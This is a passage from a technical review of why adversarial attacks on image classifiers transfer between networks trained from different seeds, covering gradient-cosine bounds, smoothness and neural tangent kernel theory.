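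In another 2019 test, Adam and colleagues studied why transfer can be easier in one direction than the other. The cosine is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain the difference. They started both networks in each pair from the same weights but trained them to have gradients of different lengths. When the lengths were 0.1 and 7.0, attacks from the network with the shorter gradient transferred 77% of the time, while attacks in the reverse direction transferred 14% of the time. The first-order condition predicts this pattern, since the target with the longer gradient loses more margin for the same cosine. But the network with the shorter gradient may also be smoother and therefore a better source, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

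### Bounds that allow for curvature

The first-order condition ignores how much the gradient changes between the original image and the altered one. *TRS* (2021) accounts for this with a smoothness constant $\beta$, defined so that moving the input a distance $d$ changes the loss gradient by at most $\beta d$. A linear function has $\beta = 0$. For untargeted attacks, the paper proves that the probability of transfer is at least

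$$(1-\alpha) - (r_s + r_t) - \frac{\epsilon(1+\alpha) - c_s(1-\alpha)}{\epsilon - c_t} - \frac{\epsilon(1-\alpha)}{\epsilon - c_t}\sqrt{2 - 2S_{\min}}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the largest share of attacks that may fail on the source, $r_s$ and $r_t$ are the two networks' ordinary error rates, and $S_{\min}$ is the lowest gradient cosine over all inputs and labels. The constant $c_s$ is the smallest distance a perturbation must reach along the source's gradient to change its label, reduced to allow for curvature. The constant $c_t$ is the largest such distance for the target, increased to allow for curvature.

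The square root comes from the distance between two unit vectors with cosine $S$, which is $\sqrt{2-2S}$. A perturbation of length $\epsilon$ can therefore move at most $\epsilon\sqrt{2-2S}$ farther along one gradient than along the other. If the gradients are similar, a perturbation that moves far enough along the source's gradient must also move some way along the target's.

The guarantee is weak for networks that differ only in their seed. Suppose neither network makes ordinary errors and the attack always fools the source. Then $c_s$ is at most $\epsilon$, and $c_t$ is positive if the target is confident about at least one image. Under these favourable assumptions, the bound is above zero only if $\sqrt{2-2S_{\min}}$ is below 1, so the cosine must exceed 0.5 at every input. The ordinary LeNet pairs had an average cosine of 0.21, so the bound doesn't guarantee any transfer between them,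 although about 30% of the iterative attacks transferred.

*TRS* also proves that the probability of transfer is at most

$$\frac{\bar{L}_s + \bar{L}_t}{\ell_{\min} - \epsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{(1+S_{\max})/2}\right) - \beta\epsilon^2}.$$

The numerator is the sum of the two networks' average losses on unaltered images. In the denominator, $\ell_{\min}$ is the lowest loss that either network gives a wrong label on an unaltered image, $B$ is the greatest length of either network's loss gradient, and $S_{\max}$ is the highest cosine between the two gradients. The bound falls when the networks are more accurate, have smaller and less similar gradients, or are smoother. It applies only when the denominator is positive, which limits it to small budgets.

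The term $\sqrt{(1+S)/2}$ is the cosine of half the angle between the gradients, which is the angle that a perturbation halfway between them makes with each. For perpendicular gradients the cosine is 0.71, so in the worked example such a perturbation would lower the target's margin by about 2.8, and a drop of 1 is enough to fool it. One perturbation can therefore fool both networks even when their gradients are perpendicular, although a single step along the source's gradient would not transfer.

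Another theorem in *TRS* does not involve gradients. It covers tasks with two labels and two networks with error rates of at most $r$. If the distribution of altered images is within total variation distance $\rho$ of the distribution of ordinary ones, an attack that fails on the source with probability at most $\alpha$ fails on the target with probability at most $\alpha + 2r + \rho$. This limit is too loose to show that accuracy alone explains the transfer of ordinary adversarial examples, which leave the true label unchanged. The source errs on at most $r$ of the ordinary images and on at least $1-\alpha$ of the altered ones, so the two distributions must differ by at least $1-\alpha-r$, which pushes the limit on the target's failure rate above 100%.

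### Smoothness against similarity

Attacks don't always transfer better from a smoother source network. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) studied sources adversarially trained with perturbation budgets of different sizes. Small budgets improved transfer to ordinary targets, but large ones reduced it. As the budget grew, smoothness improved quickly and then levelled off, while the cosine similarity between the source's and targets' gradients kept falling. They attribute the fall to training on altered images, which no longer follow the distribution of ordinary photographs.

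To measure smoothness, Zhang and colleagues replaced the constant $\beta$ with the largest curvature of the loss at each image, averaged over the data. Researchers can estimate this average, whereas $\beta$ depends on the worst point in the whole input space.

They then changed how they trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and used it to generate PGD attacks, with a budget of 8/255, on four networks with other architectures. With ordinary training, 71% to 93% of attacks succeeded, depending on the target. A strong form of CutMix, which replaces part of each training image with a patch from another, reduced this to 16% to 23%. Sharpness-aware minimization, which favours weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly, raised it to between 94% and nearly 100%. Every form of data augmentation they tested lowered the gradient cosine to some degree.

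These results show how much the training recipe affects transfer, even when the source and target learn from the same photographs. Two networks that differ only in seed share a recipe, so a difference in recipe cannot reduce transfer between them, but the smoothness their shared recipe produces can still affect it.

### Fifty models of a fly's visual system

*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) measured gradient cosines and transfer among 50 trained models of flyvis, an architecture that imitates the visual system of a fruit fly. A map of the fly's neurons determines which cell types connect, and training sets 734 free parameters along with a decoder that estimates motion. For comparison, Dhawan trained convolutional networks of three sizes on the same task and used two seeds of each size in the transfer tests.

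Each input was a short film of moving stripes. The attack used 60 steps of PGD under an $\ell_\infty$ bound, and succeeded if the estimated direction of motion ended more than 90 degrees from the true one. Dhawan tested two contrasts and two directions. One comparison used the same bound for every source at a given contrast, and the other used the smallest bound that reversed each source's own estimate.

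| Source and target | Mean gradient cosine | Transfer, fixed bound | Transfer, smallest bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fly models | 0.137 | 61.2% | 14.8% |
| Convolutional, same size, different seeds | −0.076 | 50.0% | 29.2% |
| Convolutional, different sizes | 0.027 | 42.7% | 27.1% |
| Fly model to convolutional | −0.005 | 44.5% | 10.9% |
| Convolutional to fly model | −0.005 | 24.9% | 10.7% |

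At the fixed bound, the fly models had both the highest cosine and the highest transfer rate. With the smallest bounds, attacks transferred about twice as often between the convolutional pairs as between the fly models. The comparison with same-size convolutional networks is fragile in either case because it rests on only 24 outcomes, from six ordered pairs in four conditions. Even if these outcomes were independent, 12 successes would be compatible with a true rate from about 31% to 69%. Dhawan treats the rates as descriptive for this reason.

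The fly models are more informative because there are 50 of them and attacks transfer between them much more often than their cosine would predict. At a contrast of 0.25, the fixed bound was 0.08, about 1.4 times the smallest bound that reversed a typical fly model's estimate. If the models were linear over that distance, an attack from another model would need about 70% of a direct attack's effect to reverse the estimate. The average cosine of 0.14 suggests a much smaller effect, yet 61% of the attacks transferred. General fragility is an unlikely explanation, since random noise at the smallest successful bounds never reversed an estimate in 660 trials.

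The attack's loss, the cosine between the estimated and true directions of motion, may be part of the reason. On the original film the estimate is nearly right, so the cosine is almost at its maximum and the gradient points towards whichever rotation increases the small existing error. Two models could respond identically to every change in the film and still have opposite gradients if one's initial estimate were slightly clockwise of the true direction and the other's slightly anticlockwise. If the reported cosines use this loss, they could understate how much the models share.

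### Why the cosine at the original image can miss transfer

The change in the target's margin has an exact formula that needs no assumption of linearity:

$$m_t(x+\eta) - m_t(x) = \eta \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla m_t(x + u\eta)\, du.$$

The integral is the average of the target's gradient along the straight line from the original image to the altered one. The first-order condition replaces this average with the gradient at the original image. It also assumes that $\eta$ follows the source's gradient there, but PGD recomputes the gradient at every step, so $\eta$ can end up pointing in a quite different direction.

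A simple example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that both networks have a margin of 0.8 and share a gentle slope in one direction, $a$. Each also has a fine ripple in a direction of its own, $b_s$ or $b_t$, and all three directions are perpendicular unit vectors. After a displacement $z$, the source's margin is

$$m_s = 0.8 + a \cdot z + 0.05 \sin(60\, b_s \cdot z),$$

and the target's has the same form with $b_t$. The gradients at the original image are $a + 3b_s$ and $a + 3b_t$, so their cosine is only 0.1. One step of length 1 along the source's gradient moves the image 0.32 along $a$. The target's margin falls to 0.48, and the attack does not transfer. An attack with many small steps reaches the bottom of the source's ripple after moving 0.026 along $b_s$. From there only the shared slope remains, so the attack spends almost all of its budget on $a$, lowers the target's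 margin by nearly 1 and fools it.

The ripple makes the two networks' gradients differ but barely moves their boundaries. A smoother source has smaller ripples, so it shares more of its gradient with the target. More steps do not always help, because an attack with many steps will also follow a seed-specific feature if that feature extends over a distance comparable to the budget.

*TRS* found the same contrast between one-step and many-step attacks. It trained several CIFAR-10 networks together with a penalty on the cosine between their gradients, then attacked the combined classifier with a budget of 0.02, about 5 levels out of 255. The classifier got 56.1% of the images right under FGSM but none under 50 steps of PGD. Adding a penalty on large gradients near each image raised accuracy under PGD to 15.1%. The attacks had access to all the networks, so they test whether a shared perturbation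 exists, not whether an attack on one network finds it. The second penalty also makes each network harder to fool, which may account for some of the gain.

Averaging over images can also hide transfer. If the cosine is 0.4 on half of the images and 0 on the rest, its mean is 0.2. Transfer in the first worked example needs a cosine above 0.25, so half of the attacks would transfer even though the mean is below that threshold.

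Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-Based Adversarial Attacks*, approximate the attack's objective for each network $i$ by a quadratic around $p_i$, the nearest local optimum for an attack on that network. An altered image $\tilde{x}$ falls short of that optimum by about $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tilde{x}-p_i)^\top H_i(\tilde{x}-p_i)$, where $H_i$ is the matrix of second derivatives at $p_i$. The shortfall is small if the image lies close to each network's optimum and the surface around that optimum is flat. The paper's bound on the average shortfall assumes that flatness and distance are uncorrelated, which may not hold for real networks. On this account, two networks can share adversarial examples even if their gradients at the original image are very different, as long as their optima lie close together.

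## How does kernel theory predict the same input gradient for every seed?

In a very wide network, training can fit the labels while hardly changing any single weight, so the output behaves like a linear function of the weights. Training then amounts to kernel regression, which predicts the label of a new input from its similarity to each training input. The similarity score is an average over the network's random starting weights, and with enough units this average is the same for every seed. If the network also starts with an output of zero for every input, the trained function is the same for every seed, and so is its input gradient.

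### Treating the network as linear in its weights

Let $w$ be the list of all the weights and $w_0$ their random starting values. It is enough to consider a network with a single output, $f(x; w)$, whose sign gives the predicted label, +1 or −1. If training moves the weights only a short distance, the output is approximately

$$f(x; w) \approx f_0(x) + \nabla_w f(x; w_0) \cdot (w - w_0),$$

where $f_0(x) = f(x; w_0)$ is the starting function, which the network computes before training. The gradient in this formula is taken with respect to the weights: for each weight, it gives the rate at which the output changes as that weight increases. It should not be confused with the input gradient, which FGSM and PGD follow.

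The approximation is linear in the weights but usually not in the input, as Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) point out in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*. This differs from the assumption behind FGSM, which is that the loss is nearly linear in the input close to an image. A linearised network can still have a curved boundary between the classes, because $\nabla_w f(x; w_0)$ can vary nonlinearly with $x$.

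### The neural tangent kernel

Suppose that training minimises the squared loss, $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i (f(x_i) - y_i)^2$, over $N$ training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$. If gradient descent takes very small steps, the weights move at the rate

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\lambda \sum_i (f_t(x_i) - y_i)\, \nabla_w f_t(x_i),$$

where $\lambda$ is the learning rate and $f_t$ is the network's function after training time $t$. By the chain rule, the output at any image $x$ then changes at the rate

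$$\frac{df_t(x)}{dt} = -\lambda \sum_i \Theta_t(x, x_i)\,(f_t(x_i) - y_i), \qquad \Theta_t(x, x') = \nabla_w f_t(x) \cdot \nabla_w f_t(x').$$

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced $\Theta$ and named it the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It is the inner product of the weight gradients at two inputs, and measures how much a training step on one input changes the output at the other. The kernel is large when the outputs at $x_i$ and $x$ depend on the weights in similar ways, so correcting an error at $x_i$ also shifts the output at $x$. If the weight gradients are perpendicular, the kernel is zero and the step does not change the output at $x$.

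These equations hold for any network that trains in very small steps. They don't simplify much by themselves, because the kernel depends on the random starting weights and changes as the weights move. Jacot and colleagues proved that as the layers of a fully connected network become infinitely wide, the kernel stops depending on the random starting weights and stays constant during training.

### Why every seed has the same kernel

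A network with one hidden layer shows why the starting weights stop mattering. Take

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \sum_{r=1}^{n} a_r \max(w_r \cdot x,\, 0),$$

where $n$ is the number of hidden units and each $a_r$ is +1 or −1 at random. Training changes the weight vectors $w_r$ but not the signs $a_r$. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) analysed this network in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*.

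If $w_r \cdot x$ is positive, unit $r$ is active on $x$ and its weight gradient is $a_r x / \sqrt{n}$. Otherwise its weight gradient is zero. In the inner product of the weight gradients at $x$ and $x'$, each unit that is active on both inputs contributes $a_r^2\, (x \cdot x')/n$. The random sign $a_r$ drops out because its square is 1. The kernel is therefore $x \cdot x'$ multiplied by the share of units that are active on both inputs. That share will be nearly the same for two seeds, although the units themselves will differ.

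A little geometry gives the share. A unit is active on $x$ when its weight vector points within 90 degrees of $x$. If $\varphi$ is the angle between $x$ and $x'$ in radians, the directions within 90 degrees of both cover $\pi - \varphi$ of the full circle of $2\pi$. With infinitely many units, the kernel is

$$\Theta(x, x') = \left(\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\varphi}{2\pi}\right) x \cdot x'.$$

For two inputs 30 degrees apart, the limiting share is 0.417. With 1,000 hidden units, the share varies across seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.016. With 10,000 units, the standard deviation falls to about 0.005.

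For deeper networks, Jacot and colleagues build the limiting kernel one layer at a time. Let $C^{(l)}(x, x')$ be the average, over random starting weights, of the product of the values entering a unit in layer $l$ for the two inputs. Let $\dot{C}^{(l+1)}(x, x')$ be the average product of the activation function's slopes at those values. Then

$$\Theta^{(l+1)} = \Theta^{(l)}\, \dot{C}^{(l+1)} + C^{(l+1)}, \qquad \Theta^{(1)} = C^{(1)}.$$

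The first term comes from training the layers before the last one, and the second comes from training the last layer. The formula contains averages but no individual weights. Its value depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the starting weights, all of which are the same for two networks that differ only in their seed.

Jacot and colleagues let the layers become infinitely wide one after another. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) bounded the error for finite networks in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*. If every layer of a ReLU network (one whose units work like those above) with $L$ hidden layers has a width of at least the order of $(L^6/\epsilon^4)\log(L/\delta)$, the starting kernel is within $(L+1)\epsilon$ of its limit with probability at least $1-\delta$. By this bound, halving the error takes 16 times as many units per layer.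 The network with one hidden layer needs only four times as many, so the bound probably overstates the width needed.

Jacot and colleagues also plotted the kernel of four-layer networks at widths 500 and 10,000, using ten random initialisations for each. The kernel varied less between the wider networks, but its average was very similar at both widths.

### Why training leaves the kernel fixed

The factor $1/\sqrt{n}$ also keeps the kernel nearly constant during training. To correct an error in the output, gradient descent moves each weight vector $w_r$ by about $1/\sqrt{n}$. Each move changes the output by about $1/n$, because the unit's contribution carries another factor of $1/\sqrt{n}$. Every move is in a direction that reduces the error, so the $n$ changes add up and are enough to fit the labels.

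The starting weight vectors do not get shorter as the network gets wider, so a move of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ changes whether a unit is active only if the unit was already close to switching. The share of such units is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. The kernel depends only on which units are active, and *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2018) uses this to show that the kernel stays close to its starting value.

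Lee and colleagues proved a similar result for deeper networks. If the learning rate is below a limit that depends on the kernel's largest and smallest eigenvalues, the kernel's change over the whole of training and the difference between the outputs of the network and its linearised version at a given input both shrink at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$. In their experiment with ReLU networks trained on 128 handwritten digits, the kernel's change shrank faster, at close to $1/n$.

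However, Lee and colleagues found that the starting kernel approaches its infinite-width limit at the slower rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$. At practical widths, two seeds can therefore have noticeably different starting kernels even if each network stays close to its own. So good agreement between a network and its linearised version is not evidence that different seeds have the same input gradient.

Training in which the kernel hardly changes is called the kernel regime, or lazy training. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) showed that whether training is lazy depends on how the output is scaled, not only on width. If the factor $1/\sqrt{n}$ in the network above becomes $1/n$, the weight vectors must move a distance that does not shrink with width, and the kernel changes even in an infinitely wide network.

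Their criterion for the kernel regime under squared loss is

$$\lVert f_0(X) - Y \rVert\, \frac{\lVert D^2 f \rVert}{\lVert D f \rVert^2} \ll 1,$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are the training inputs and labels, and $Df$ and $D^2f$ are the first and second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, at the start of training. The left side is small if the network can correct its initial errors before the weights move far enough for the curvature to matter. If the starting output is zero, multiplying the output by a constant $\alpha$ divides the left side by $\alpha$. Even a narrow network can therefore enter the kernel regime. Its kernel would stay fixed during training but would still differ from seed to seed, because only width makes the random averages agree.

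### Solving the training equation

Once the kernel is fixed, the equation for the outputs is linear and has an exact solution. Write $\Theta(X,X)$ for the Gram matrix, the $N \times N$ table of kernel values between training inputs, and $\Theta(x,X)$ for the row of kernel values between a new input $x$ and each training input. The errors on the training data shrink as

$$f_t(X) - Y = e^{-\lambda \Theta(X,X) t}\,(f_0(X) - Y).$$

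The matrix exponential multiplies the part of the error along each eigenvector of the Gram matrix by $e^{-\lambda \mu t}$, where $\mu$ is that eigenvector's eigenvalue. Training therefore removes errors along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues first. Adding up the resulting changes at a new input gives

$$f_t(x) = f_0(x) + \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\left(I - e^{-\lambda \Theta(X,X) t}\right)(Y - f_0(X)).$$

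The formula is easiest to read from right to left. $Y - f_0(X)$ is the gap between each training label and the network's initial output, and multiplying it by the bracket gives the part of that gap that training has closed by time $t$. The inverse matrix turns the result into one coefficient for each training input, accounting for the similarities among the inputs. $\Theta(x,X)$ then weights each coefficient by its training input's similarity to $x$. After long training, the bracket becomes the identity matrix and the network fits every label exactly.

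The inverse must exist for this to work. Jacot and colleagues proved that it does for networks with at least one hidden layer and a non-polynomial activation function, if the training inputs are distinct and all have length 1.

Lee and colleagues tested the solution on 100 networks, each with three hidden layers of 8,192 units, trained on 128 examples. The mean and spread of the networks' outputs closely followed the predicted values throughout training. The predicted spread comes entirely from $f_0$, since everything else in the formula is the same for every seed. Setting $f_0$ to zero leaves

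$$f_t(x) = \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\left(I - e^{-\lambda \Theta(X,X) t}\right)Y,$$

which is the kernel regression solution.

Widening a network does not eliminate the function it computes before training, so researchers remove that function in other ways. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, start two copies of a network with identical weights and take the difference between their outputs, divided by $\sqrt{2}$. This difference is zero before training, and the pair has the same kernel as a single copy.

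A method that takes less computation duplicates only the last hidden layer and gives the two copies opposite output weights. *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks* (2019) proves that this removes all earlier layers' contribution to the kernel, so the method can change what a deep network learns.

*On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* instead multiplies the output by a small constant, which shrinks the starting function relative to the labels. This also shrinks the kernel, but the change cancels in the product $\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}$, so the smaller kernel only slows training.

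Tsilivis and Kempe train an ordinary network, subtract $f_0(x)$ from its output, and compare the result with the formula. This subtraction does not remove the $f_0(X)$ inside the last bracket.

### The gradient and the attack

Only $\Theta(x,X)$ in the kernel regression solution depends on the new input, so differentiating with respect to $x$ gives

$$\nabla_x f_t(x) = \sum_i c_i(t)\, \nabla_x \Theta(x, x_i), \qquad c(t) = \Theta(X,X)^{-1}\left(I - e^{-\lambda \Theta(X,X) t}\right)Y.$$

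The coefficients $c_i(t)$ depend on the kernel, the training data and the length of training. None of the terms contains a starting weight, so the theory predicts a cosine of 1 between the gradients of any two seeds at every input.

Tsilivis and Kempe turn this gradient into an attack by treating $f_t(x)$ as the score in a two-label classifier with cross-entropy loss. The gradient of that loss is $\nabla_x f_t(x)$ times a number whose sign is opposite to the correct label, $y$. The FGSM attack is therefore

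$$\tilde{x} = x - y\,\epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x f_t(x)\right).$$

With more than two labels, the loss gradient also depends on the probability the network assigns to each label. Kernel theory predicts the same outputs for every seed, so it predicts the same probabilities too.

An attacker who knows the architecture, the training data and the training time could compute this perturbation before anyone trains the network. Tsilivis and Kempe computed such perturbations, then trained networks and tested the attacks on them.

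The prediction also covers gradients away from the original image. If two networks compute the same function, PGD takes the same path on both, and even the shortest perturbation that fools one will fool the other. Ordinary networks are less similar than this, since perturbations that stop at the source network's decision boundary rarely transfer between them.

### An example with two training points

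As an example, we train the network with one hidden layer, infinitely many units and a starting function of zero on the points (1, 0), labelled +1, and (0, 1), labelled −1. Each point is at an angle of zero to itself, so its kernel value with itself is 0.5. The two points are perpendicular, so their inner product and their kernel value are zero. The Gram matrix is therefore 0.5 times the identity matrix and its inverse is 2 times the identity, so the coefficients after long training are 2 and −2.

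Now consider the test point $x$ = (0.866, 0.5), which has length 1 and lies 30 degrees from the first training point.

| Training point | Angle to $x$ | Share of units active on both | Inner product with $x$ | Kernel value | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 30° | 0.417 | 0.866 | 0.361 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 60° | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.167 | −2 |

The output is $2 \times 0.361 - 2 \times 0.167 = 0.388$. It is positive, so the network predicts +1.

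Moving $x$ changes both its inner products with the training points and its angles to them. The changes in the inner products alone give an input gradient of (0.833, −0.667). Including the changes in the angles brings it to (1.051, −1.043). If +1 is the correct label, FGSM lowers the first coordinate and raises the second, each by $\epsilon$. To first order, the output falls by $(1.051 + 1.043)\,\epsilon = 2.094\,\epsilon$, so the predicted label flips when $\epsilon$ reaches $0.388/2.094 = 0.185$.

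Swapping the two coordinates swaps the training points and reverses the sign of the output, so the boundary is the line where the coordinates are equal. The altered point reaches it when $0.866 - \epsilon = 0.5 + \epsilon$, so the exact budget is $\epsilon = 0.183$. The first-order estimate is about 1% too high.

Stopping training early would not change the attack in this example. Both eigenvalues of the Gram matrix are 0.5, so at time $t$ the output and the gradient are both $1 - e^{-\lambda t/2}$ times their final values, which leaves the required budget the same. With real data the eigenvalues differ, and the direction of the gradient can change as training fits the parts of the labels that it learns more slowly.

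### What the prediction assumes

The prediction of one gradient for every seed relies on five assumptions.

- The network is infinitely wide. Proofs for finite networks can require enormous widths. For the network with one hidden layer, one guarantee that training stays well behaved needs a width that grows as $N^6$, which is $10^{24}$ for 10,000 images before counting other factors. Such conditions are sufficient but may be far from necessary. Lee and colleagues found close agreement between a residual network with 1,024 channels per layer and its linearised version on all of CIFAR-10, although in their other tests the gap grew with the size of the dataset.
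- The kernel stays fixed, which requires suitable scaling and a small learning rate as well as width. Networks that learn features do not meet this condition.
- Training uses squared loss. The exact formula needs this, but agreement between seeds does not. With a fixed kernel and a starting function of zero, another loss gives a different training equation that still contains only the kernel, the data and the labels. Cross-entropy does make a fixed kernel harder to maintain, because the outputs can keep growing. Lee and colleagues found that the network and its linearised version could then separate late in training.
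- Both networks train on the same data. The order of the images should not affect the final result if the linearised network fits every label, because each update is a combination of the weight gradients at the training images and only one total combination fits them all. Random crops and flips are different, since each seed then trains on different versions of the images.
- The starting function is zero.

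Another problem is that the theorems for finite networks bound differences in outputs, while the prediction is about input gradients. Two functions can have almost equal outputs but very different slopes, like the rippled margins described earlier.

The two-point example shows that this concern is real. In a finite linearised network, the starting weights determine which units are on at each input, so the input gradient at almost every point omits the effect of units switching on or off. With many units, this gradient would be close to (0.833, −0.667), even though the outputs match the kernel's. The actual network's gradient includes the missing part because training switches some units on or off at $x$. The number of these units grows only as $\sqrt{n}$, but each changes the gradient by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so their combined effect does not vanish. In this example, the two gradients have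 a cosine of 0.99 and their components have the same signs, so FGSM would produce the same perturbation from either.

An attack can transfer between networks with similar outputs even if their input gradients differ. Hou and colleagues bound the difference between the output of a sufficiently wide network and the kernel solution, at every point of a bounded region and throughout training. In the two-point example, an attack with a budget of 0.2 lowers the kernel's output to −0.036, so it would fool every network whose output stays within 0.03 of the kernel's. But the bound shrinks only as about $n^{-1/12}$, where $n$ is the network's width, so halving it takes roughly 4,000 times as many units.

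## Do attacks computed from the kernel fool trained networks?

Attacks computed from the kernel alone fool trained networks, at least when the networks are wide and train close to the kernel regime. In Tsilivis and Kempe's tests on networks with one hidden layer, these attacks lowered accuracy about as much as attacks that used each network's own weights. They did not test whether attacks transfer between networks trained from different seeds, but their measurements limit how much the input gradients of two such networks can differ.

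### How the experiment worked

The networks have the form analysed in the last section, with fixed random signs in the second layer. Tsilivis and Kempe used 1,000 or 10,000 hidden units and drew the starting weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01. They computed the attack from the exact kernel, using the formula from the last section.

The two tasks were recognising handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset with ten classes, and telling cars from aeroplanes, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images of each. For each dataset, three networks were trained from different seeds. Training ran for 100,000 steps with squared loss and a learning rate of 0.01. Each step used the whole training set, so there were no batches to shuffle and the seed affected only the starting weights and the fixed signs.

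During training, they compared the input gradient of the network's cross-entropy loss with the same gradient computed from the kernel formula for the matching training time. They built an FGSM attack from each and tried both on the network, with a budget of 0.3 for the digits and 8/255 for the photographs. They also derived other kernel attacks for tasks with many classes, such as one that pushes only towards the wrong label whose score the attack can raise most relative to the correct one, but found little difference in practice.

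Before measuring a network, they subtracted its starting function from its output. The next section covers how much this subtraction matters. They also set the conversion between training steps and kernel time by hand, choosing the kernel time that corresponded to step 1,000 and scaling all other times in proportion. This choice probably did not create the agreement they found, because the same conversion factor would also have to make the gradients match at steps 100 and 100,000. However, an attacker working before training would still need to know the factor.

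### How closely the networks followed the kernel

Tsilivis and Kempe report very strong alignment between the two gradients throughout training. They give the cosines only as curves, which lie roughly between 0.86 and 0.96 for cars and aeroplanes. The plot for digits runs from 0.70 to 1.00. By comparison, the ordinary LeNets described earlier had a mean cosine of 0.21 with each other.

The cosines are below 1, the value the theory predicts for infinite width. There are several possible reasons, which the experiment does not separate. A finite network's starting kernel differs slightly from the infinite-width limit. The small starting weights may also matter. For a 3,072-value image, a hidden unit's weight vector starts with a length of about 0.55, whereas weights with a standard deviation of 1 would give a length of about 55. A change of the same size rotates a shorter vector more, so more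 units switch on or off and the kernel changes more. Some influence of the starting function also remains after the subtraction.

Tsilivis and Kempe measured each attack by the share of all altered images that the network still classified correctly, including images it had misclassified before they were altered. Attacks computed from the kernel and from the network itself reduced this share by similar amounts throughout training, and both eventually brought it to 0%. At that point, the kernel's attack fooled the network on every image the network had originally classified correctly, so the transfer rate from kernel to network is 100% under the stricter counting rules as well.

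For digits, Tsilivis and Kempe plot accuracy under attack from step 100 onwards, on a scale that stops at 2%. A budget of 0.3 is evidently so large that the networks fail almost completely from early in training. An attack with a much lower cosine might have had the same effect, so the overlapping accuracy curves are weak evidence that the gradients match. For cars and aeroplanes, accuracy under attack starts well above zero and then falls, so the agreement between the two attacks is stronger evidence.

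The experiment doesn't compare the kernel attacks with random noise, although noise should do far less damage. It also covers only one-step attacks. Tsilivis and Kempe argue that if the gradients are similar, the kernel can be used to imitate any attack that follows a network's gradient. But PGD, which takes several steps, also uses gradients at points away from the original image, where they did not measure the similarity. They call for further tests across architectures, kernels and datasets.

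### From the kernel to a second seed

Tsilivis and Kempe say that the three seeds' gradients differ very little and centre on the kernel's gradient. They call this a manifestation of transfer, "at least for models with the same architecture". However, they plotted each network's cosine with the kernel. Networks can have the same cosine with the kernel and still differ from each other, just as the ribs of an umbrella all make the same angle with the handle but point in different directions.

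Some arithmetic fills the gap. Let $k$ be the direction of the kernel's gradient at an image, scaled to length 1, and let $c$ be a network's cosine with it. The direction of network $i$'s gradient is then

$$u_i = c\,k + \sqrt{1-c^2}\; d_i,$$

where $d_i$ has length 1 and is perpendicular to $k$. The term $c\,k$ is the shared part of the gradient, which is the same for every seed, and the remainder is the seed-specific part. For two networks with the same $c$, the gradient cosine is

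$$u_1 \cdot u_2 = c^2 + (1-c^2)\, d_1 \cdot d_2.$$

In the worst case the seed-specific parts point in opposite directions, so $d_1 \cdot d_2 = -1$ and the cosine is $2c^2 - 1$. If they are independent and have no preferred direction, $d_1 \cdot d_2$ is close to zero and the cosine is about $c^2$.

| Each network's cosine with the kernel | Lowest possible cosine between two networks | Cosine if the seed-specific parts are unrelated |
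|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| 0.70 | −0.02 | 0.49 |

For cars and aeroplanes, then, two seeds probably had a gradient cosine of at least 0.74. For digits the worst case at the bottom of the plotted range would allow perpendicular gradients, but chance would almost never produce it. Seeds are independent draws from one distribution, so the average cosine over many pairs of seeds is the squared length of the average direction:

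$$\mathbb{E}[u_1 \cdot u_2] = \lVert \mathbb{E}[u] \rVert^2 \geq (\mathbb{E}[u] \cdot k)^2.$$

The right side is the square of the average cosine with the kernel, so two seeds are on average at least as similar as the last column indicates.

The networks' gradients are more similar to each other than that if all finite networks depart from the kernel in the same way. An error in matching the clocks, for instance, would shift the kernel's gradient relative to all three networks at once. Averaging the three networks' gradients would test for a shared departure. If each gradient has a cosine of 0.90 with the kernel's and the seed-specific parts are unrelated, the average should have a cosine of 0.96, whereas a fully shared departure would leave it at 0.90.

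By the first-order condition, when $c = 0.90$, an attack computed from the kernel has about 90% of a direct attack's effect, and one computed from another seed has about 81%. An attack of size 8/255 from another seed would then have about the same effect as a direct attack of size 6.5/255. An attack computed on several seeds together, like those of Gubri and colleagues, would be closer to the kernel attack if the seed-specific parts are unrelated.

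Ordinary networks are far from this setting. For the LeNets, the cosine between seeds is 0.21, so by the same arithmetic, the cosine between each network's gradient and whatever direction they share is only about 0.46. The shared part would then make up 21% of each gradient's squared length, compared with 81% when $c = 0.90$.

### What the shared gradient consists of

The kernel formula also divides the shared gradient into separate pieces. The Gram matrix of the training images has eigenvectors $v_i$ with eigenvalues $\mu_i$, one for each training image. Tsilivis and Kempe use them to write the prediction after long training as a sum of functions, which they call features:

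$$f(x) = \sum_i f^{(i)}(x), \qquad f^{(i)}(x) = \frac{1}{\mu_i}\,\big(\Theta(x,X)\, v_i\big)\,(v_i \cdot Y).$$

Each eigenvector assigns a number to every training image. The factor $v_i \cdot Y$ measures how well those numbers match the labels, and $\Theta(x,X)\,v_i$ measures how well they match the new image's similarities to the training images. The input gradient of $f$ is the sum of the features' gradients, so we can trace an attack's direction back to particular features.

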